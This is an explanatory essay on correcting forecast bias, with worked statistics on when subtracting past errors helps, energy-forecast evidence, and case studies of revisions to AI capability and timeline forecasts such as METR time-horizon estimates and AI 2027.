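The road allowance hardly changed, but the 2004 figure for rail was about twice what the larger sample supports. The 2004 figure was based on 46 rail projects, only three of them British. If the newer figure is right, adding 40% made the budget for a typical rail project about 18% larger than necessary for a 50% chance of covering the cost.

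### When subtracting the bias pays

Statisticians can work out when a correction is worth making. Suppose a forecaster's errors have averaged +10, so she adds 10 to her next forecast. If the bias is still +10, the correction removes it, as with the battery prices. If the bias has moved to −5, the correction changes the average error from −5 to −15.

She also has to estimate the bias from a limited number of past errors. If individual errors scatter around the bias with standard deviation s, the average of n independent errors typically misses the true bias by s/√n. The expected squared error of the next forecast is then

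without correction: s² + (new bias)²

with correction: s² + s²/n + (new bias − old bias)².

The term s²/n is the error added by having to estimate the bias, and it is present even if the bias hasn't changed. The table shows the typical size of the next error when the old bias was +10, s is 10 and the forecaster has four past errors. The middle row is for a forecaster who adds only half the average past error.

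| Correction | Bias still +10 | Bias now −5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Half the average past error | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| All of it | 11.2 | 18.7 |

The full correction helps if the bias has stayed the same, but it hurts more than that if the bias has moved to −5. To reduce expected squared error, she should make it only if she is at least 75% sure that the bias has not changed. The half correction brings almost the same benefit with much less risk, and is worth making if she is at least about 54% sure. That favors correcting only partly when a bias may not last.

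She might instead test whether the past errors show a statistically significant bias, and correct only if they do. Goodwin and Lawton (2003) examined this approach in *Debiasing forecasts* and found that always correcting was usually better, even when the test's assumptions held. The example above suggests why. With a stable bias, correcting helps as soon as the bias exceeds s/√n, which is 5 here. But with only four errors, the average error would have to reach about 16 to be significant in the usual test. If she waited for significance, she would usually leave a real bias of 10 uncorrected.

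That advice applies when the bias is stable. The test uses only past errors, so a significant result does not show that the bias will continue. For instance, British statisticians' projections of life expectancy were too low for decades and then became too high.

### Past errors as a guide to the range

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues tried bias correction on 18 quantities in the US Energy Information Administration's yearly outlook, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They measured the agency's errors up to 2002, then shifted its forecasts from 2003 to 2014 by the median past error. For most quantities, the original forecasts were more accurate than the shifted ones. The correction clearly helped only with coal production and household energy use.

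The agency's past errors were much more useful for setting a range around each forecast. Kaack and colleagues kept the forecast unchanged and centered a bell curve on it, with the same spread as the past errors. For example, if past errors at a given horizon had a standard deviation of 15%, a forecast of 1,000 gets a range of about 810 to 1,190, which should contain the outcome four times in five. This method was the best or second-best of the four they tried for 14 of the 18 quantities. Only 14% of outcomes fell between the agency's own published high and low scenarios.

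The size of the agency's errors was therefore more stable than their direction. For example, a gas price forecast can be far too low before a shortage and far too high after a new drilling technique spreads. The test covers little more than a decade, though, and the shale boom and the financial crisis affected many of the 18 quantities at once. Bias correction might have done better in a calmer decade.

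Reference class forecasting also uses past errors to widen the forecast's range, which is why the £4 billion railway has two different allowances. A planner who adds only the average overrun will still go over budget about half the time.

### Corrections to AI forecasts

A few AI forecasters have explained how they changed their forecasts after earlier misses. Todd, who scored other people's forecasts as well as his own, identified two mistakes behind his low forecasts of early 2025. First, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. Second, he tended to think of gains in test scores as added percentage points rather than multiples, so he would treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when the equivalent is a rise from 10% to 20%.

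Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. For example, he predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would take an expert six hours. That was about twice what most forecasters expected, and in October he thought the prediction was on track. This is his own assessment of a small number of forecasts. He also changed his reasoning instead of adding a fixed amount to every forecast, so even a clear improvement would be only weak evidence that simple bias correction works.

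Ajeya Cotra of METR raised her forecast above the trend and soon decided that she had not raised it enough. In January 2026, the best AI model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress seemed to have sped up recently, so she forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40.

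In February METR estimated that a newer model could already handle tasks of about 12 hours. By early March Cotra thought her forecast of 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could create hard enough tasks to measure progress through December, so it may never be possible to score either forecast precisely.

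AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, had the opposite problem. In it, AI automates all coding by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate from publication onward, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which added roughly another year.

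The correction depended on how they combined the data. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories gave a pace of 75%, though they considered that method worse. By July, preliminary figures had raised their main estimate to about 75% too, which would bring the end of the scenario forward to late 2028. A single rate also doesn't show that the errors ran in both directions. Scores on a coding benchmark reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, when they had expected 85%, while OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion.

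In November the group moved its forecasts earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now think an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

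If METR is right, the group corrected for past optimism shortly before the pace increased, and its February dates were too late. But METR's estimate is rough (it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate), and Lifland and colleagues warn that their quick analysis may contain errors. Revising a forecast also doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong, because the predicted events have not happened yet.

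These cases are too few to show whether correcting AI forecasts usually helps. The forecasters all followed the same few companies over the same two years, so a single speed-up could make all their earlier forecasts look too cautious. People may also be more likely to write about a forecast that went badly wrong than about a correction that worked. The cases do show that a correction can be in the right direction but far too small, as Cotra thinks hers was, and that a carefully measured one can look out of date within nine months.

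## What does early AI over-optimism say about AI forecasts made today?

People who know that the founders of AI were too optimistic still disagree about how to treat a forecast made today. Some discount it because AI has been oversold before. Some ignore the early record because the people, methods and evidence have all changed. Others give more weight to the record of recent forecasts, which mostly underestimated what AI could do, so they would move new forecasts earlier. A more cautious option is to keep the central estimate and widen the range around it.

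### Discounting today's forecasts

Muehlhauser studied early AI forecasts partly because he kept hearing that their over-optimism was a reason to discount newer ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell strengthened that argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She thought the cycles of optimism and disappointment came partly from mistakes that researchers keep making. One is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, as the field's founders did with chess.

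A recurring mistake is a better reason to discount new forecasts than a record of past errors alone, because the same mistake could bias them too. But identifying the mistake doesn't establish how large the bias is now. In 2021, Mitchell listed self-driving cars, household robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and Waymo opened its San Francisco taxi service to everyone in 2024. Someone who judged by the earlier disappointments would probably have expected both to take longer.

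Discounting for over-optimism does suit the boldest public claims. Four of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 were too optimistic, although the site deliberately picks bold ones.

### How large should the discount be?

The size of the discount depends on how large the early forecasters' error was and how much of it was due to chance, because bad luck doesn't help predict the next error. To use invented numbers, if their waiting times were too short by a factor of 3, something they expected in 20 years took 60. If chance accounts for half of that error, measured in logarithms because it is a ratio, the lasting bias is a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

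Today's forecasters may share only part of that bias. Let ρ be the correlation between the two groups' biases. If ρ is 0, knowing the old bias is no help in guessing the new one, and if ρ is 1, the two are the same. Assume also that biases vary by about as much among new forecasters as among old ones, and that technology forecasters in general lean neither way. The best estimate is then

corrected wait = forecast wait × 3^(ρ/2).

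| Correlation between old and new biases | A ten-year forecast becomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 11.2 years |
| 0.5 | 13.2 years |
| 0.8 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 17.3 years |

At a correlation of 0.2, the early record adds little more than a year to the forecast wait, while at 0.8 it adds more than five. The size of the early error matters less. If the founders' waiting times had been too short by a factor of 10 instead of 3, a correlation of 0.2 would still give a wait of only 12.6 years. Finding worse forecasts from the 1960s is therefore less useful than estimating the correlation more accurately.

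The correction is also justified only if the new forecast doesn't already account for the long wait. A forecast from Laplace's rule does, so correcting it for the founders' failures would count those failures twice.

### What old and new forecasters share

Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because there is only one early record to compare with the present. But it should be higher the more today's forecasters have in common with the founders. The table compares the founders with two groups whose forecasts people quote today.

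| | Founders, 1957 to 1970 | Expert panels today | Company leaders today |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A few researchers | Hundreds of specialists and some superforecasters | A few executives |
| Method | Judgement from a few early programs | Judgement and past trends | Past trends and unpublished results |
| Incentive | Funding and attention | Little to gain from an early date | Investment, customers and recruits |
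| Quantity | Human-level AI, and feats such as winning at chess | Test scores, revenue and dates for milestones | Human-level AI and the replacement of workers |

Today's AI forecasts come from entirely different people than the early ones did. Simon, Newell, Good, McCarthy and Minsky have all died, and today's panels recruit well beyond a few laboratories. According to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel has more than 330 members from computer science, industry, economics and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters who earned their records in geopolitical tournaments.

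Methods have changed too, though less completely. The founders had a few working programs and no trend to extend. Forecasters now have years of test scores, but they don't always use them. In the 2025 survey, respondents badly underestimated AI's scores in hacking contests, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests this was partly because they talked about how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in its scores. One old method has also survived. Moravec compared computers with the brain to predict when AI would reach human level, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a much more careful version of that comparison in a report for Open Philanthropy.

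Incentives have changed least, at least for people who need money to build AI. An executive raising billions of dollars has the same reason to predict an early date as a laboratory head had in 1965, though a professor answering an anonymous survey does not.

The quantity being forecast may matter as much as any of these. Someone who predicts when AI will match people at nearly everything is answering the same question Minsky did. Nobody in the 1960s was predicting next year's score on a programming test, and a forecaster who does so now can start from last year's score. A correlation of 0.2 or less seems reasonable for a panel's forecast of test scores, while 0.5 or more is easier to defend for an executive's prediction that AI will soon replace a whole occupation. These figures are guesses, but they show why it makes little sense to discount all AI forecasts by the same amount.

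### Ignoring the early record

The best evidence for ignoring the early forecasts is that AI researchers noticed their mistake. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, partly because they had learned from the founders' failure. He quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that older researchers gradually realised in the 1970s that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". According to Nilsson, the field shifted that decade from general problem-solvers to programs for specific tasks.

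Researchers who stop naming dates may still hold mistaken beliefs about them, however. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, so there is almost no evidence of whether the typical expert became more accurate in that period. Researchers might also become too cautious after earlier forecasts prove too optimistic. The surveyed researchers' median date of 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics could reflect such an overcorrection, but most of them were not mathematicians and may have had little idea how close AI was.

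Ignoring the record of early AI over-optimism means assuming that past and future errors are uncorrelated, which is hard to justify while some of the old incentives remain. For a panel's forecasts, though, the mistake would be small. Using a correlation of 0 instead of 0.2 shifts the forecast by about one year for every ten years forecast, much less than such forecasts usually miss by.

### Moving forecasts earlier

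Todd provides the main evidence for shifting forecasts toward faster progress. The outcome fell within his range for three of his five formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and progress was much faster than he predicted for the other two.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recommends trusting particular people more. As a journalist in 2015, he wrote an article criticizing the effective altruism movement's growing interest in AI. He thought that if AI were so important, more mainstream institutions would be preparing for it, and he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now considers that a serious mistake and works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Investment was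 on course for $650 to $700 billion, so a forecast that many people had found extreme was at least 20% too low.

Matthews picked this group after it had turned out to be right, which makes its record look better than that of people who reason the same way. He mentions one counterexample, the Extropians, technology enthusiasts of the 1990s whose speculative forecasts went badly wrong. He is now extremely sceptical of predictions of 30% yearly economic growth, which he would have dismissed outright in 2015. This modest change doesn't require him to believe that every bold AI forecast underestimates the pace of progress.

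The correlation matters as much here as it does for the early record. Suppose recent forecasters' waiting times were too long by a factor of 3, and half of that was chance. Correcting for the rest would shorten a ten-year forecast to 6.4 years at a correlation of 0.8, and to 9.0 years at 0.2. A correlation of 0.8 is more plausible here than it was for the founders, because today's forecasts often come from the same people as the recent ones, who use similar methods to answer similar questions.

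A correction based on past errors applies only to similar questions. In the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, an adjustment that improved forecasts of benchmark scores would have made forecasts of computing power worse.

Chance may also explain more than half of the recent errors, because many of them are not independent of each other. If it explains three-quarters, a correlation of 0.8 gives 8.0 years instead of 6.4.

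### One surprise, many misses

When a leading AI company finds a better way to train a model to reason, the model's scores in mathematics, programming and science rise within months, customers spend more, and rivals copy the method. A forecaster who didn't foresee the new method will be too pessimistic about all of these outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten outcomes a 10% chance, and all ten happen. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of that would be one in ten billion by her own estimates, and her judgement would clearly be bad. But if a single breakthrough would bring about all ten, and she gave that breakthrough a 10% chance, she could expect this one time in ten. Under the formula for overlapping forecasts, ten errors with a correlation of 0.8 carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

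The same cause can affect several years of forecasts. In early 2025, Todd doubted that the faster pace would last, which lowered his forecasts for several tests and dates. Forecasters who now expect that pace to continue have already corrected for this doubt, so raising their forecasts again because of his past misses would correct for it twice. Todd also says he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. Forecasters who still leave that out may need more than one correction.

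### Is there a flaw at all?

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the writer Scott Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there. He writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one. But he also found that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

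There is a reasonable case for the experts' view. Even if a forecaster's probabilities are perfectly accurate, one in twenty of the events she gives a 5% chance will happen, and people will remember those. If AI questions share a cause, her failures will also come in clusters. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives an example of how a short record can mislead. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so one happens every 50 years on average. In every year without one, a forecaster who correctly says 2% scores slightly worse than one who says 0%, and may therefore have the worse record for decades.

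Sempere's article also gives a reason to suspect a real flaw. Expecting slower change than people think is a useful habit for short-term questions, but it may fail over longer periods. Forecasters can pick up this habit without knowing where it came from or when it stops working. That would fit the superforecasters' larger misses on AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

Alexander reports that forecasts by AI systems, which now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, have also been too pessimistic about AI. Pride or the fear of looking foolish can hardly explain that. But developers train these systems on human writing and test them on the same sort of short-term questions, so the systems may have the same bias.

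"Every year" is also somewhat too strong. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too high on a third, and in 2023 Alexander himself judged researchers' 2016 forecasts to be "just right" overall. Even without any bias, three years of misses would all fall in the same direction one time in four. Counting misses is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute. A more informative test would be to collect all the outcomes that forecasters gave a 5% chance, including those that never happened, and check whether about one in twenty came true in each of several years. If the share stayed well above 5% among forecasters who had already accepted the faster pace, the case for a flaw would be much stronger.

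### From capabilities to politics

The recent record also mainly covers what AI can do, while the next few years may depend more on how people respond to it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, therefore argues that people with excellent records on AI may now forecast less well. They succeeded largely by extending steady trends in capability, even when the results sounded like science fiction. No trend line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, how voters will react to losing their jobs, or whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt chip supplies.

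Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before he helped write AI 2027. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and later to work as agents. He also expected a large surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet that split into separate ideological versions. The propaganda surge was smaller than he feared, and the internet did not split. He has said he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

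AI 2027 shows a similar contrast. Nardo considers its technical forecasts roughly on track. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

The two scenarios share an author, so they are little more than one forecaster's record. In most of these cases, though, Kokotajlo expected AI to change politics and culture more than it did, while people forecasting AI capabilities mostly expected too little progress. Moving every AI forecast earlier would have made Kokotajlo's political forecasts worse.

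Economic forecasts have not erred consistently in one direction. Forecasters were much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue, but those who expected no large effect on total output or employment by now were right. A company can multiply its sales several times and still be a small part of the economy. Even a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on politics, since governments may block the training of new models and companies may agree to slow down.

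Nardo also sees evidence in the forecasts themselves that the important questions have become harder. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story at a weekend workshop and gave a single course of events five years ahead. AI 2027 took a team months and looked only about two years ahead, yet it gives wide ranges of dates, which also depend on whether companies agree to slow down. The wide ranges could also mean that the forecasters have become more honest about what they don't know.

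### Widening the range

Kaack and colleagues' work on American energy forecasts is the best precedent for keeping a forecast's central estimate and widening the range around it. Past errors helped them predict the likely size of the next error much more than its direction. AI forecasts show the same pattern. The field's founders were too optimistic by decades, researchers were too pessimistic by decades about AI in mathematics, and people in the 2010s made large errors in both directions at the same time.

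The invented numbers from earlier show how much the range matters. Suppose about a third of such forecasts are wrong by more than a factor of three. At a correlation of 0.2, the corrected forecast is 11.2 years, with an 80% chance that the true wait is between about 3 and 45 years. At 0.8, it is 15.5 years, with an 80% range of about 4 to 56. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore moves the central forecast by about four years, while each range spans more than 40.

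A wider range matters even if the central estimate stays the same. For example, a forecaster might expect human-level AI in ten years, with an 80% range of 7 to 14 years, and give it less than a 1% chance of arriving within five. If she keeps the ten-year estimate but allows for typical errors of a factor of three, that chance rises to about 26%, as does the chance that it will take more than 20 years. A government that had planned only for the narrow range would then have to prepare for both much earlier and much later arrival.

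But widening the range is no substitute for correcting an error whose cause is known. In late 2025, a forecaster who realised that she had been using an outdated trend needed to raise her forecast. If she had only widened the range, her best guess would still have been too low. Widening also makes a forecast less useful, since almost any outcome would fit a range of 3 to 45 years. The method works best for long-range questions, where large errors are common and the direction of the next one is unknown. For next year's test scores, the errors in recent one-year forecasts are a better guide to the range than errors from the 1960s.

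### Revising a forecast before the evidence arrives

Someone who accepts any of these arguments about the direction of errors should change their forecast now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this principle to his own beliefs about the danger of AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He describes people who become much more worried whenever a better model appears, even though they had expected the improvement. If they can foresee becoming more worried, they already have reason to be.

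The principle doesn't mean that nobody should be able to guess which way a belief will move. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero. The average of her possible future beliefs is

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%,

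which is what she believes already. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule, that a likely small change in one direction must balance an unlikely large change in the other.

This also limits how likely a forecaster should think it is that her estimate will rise sharply. If she gives an event a probability p, the chance she assigns to her estimate ever reaching x times p should be at most 1/x. Otherwise the average of her future estimates would be higher than p. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should therefore be at least 75% sure that she will never raise this to 20%.

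Carlsmith found he had broken the principle himself. In an earlier report, he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% if such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided 5% was too low.

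Repeated revisions in one direction don't prove that a forecaster has made this mistake. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* questions the advice that people whose estimates keep rising should move straight to where the trend leads. A forecaster who expected AI progress to stall at some point should raise her estimate a little each year that it continues, but she could not have known in advance that it wouldn't stall. One reader of Carlsmith's essay also cited Farmer and colleagues' work on interest rates, where slow but faultless learning produced revisions that look predictable in hindsight.

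A forecaster who expects her estimate to rise or fall on average should revise it now. Suppose that over three years she has raised her estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 20% to 30% and then to 45%. If she thinks another year of evidence has a 75% chance of raising it to 50% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 30%, the average is still 45%, so she should leave it there despite the earlier increases. But if she expects to be at about 60% next year because progress always surprises her, she should say 60% today. Likewise, someone who says 60% but expects to return to 40% once the excitement fades should say 40% today.
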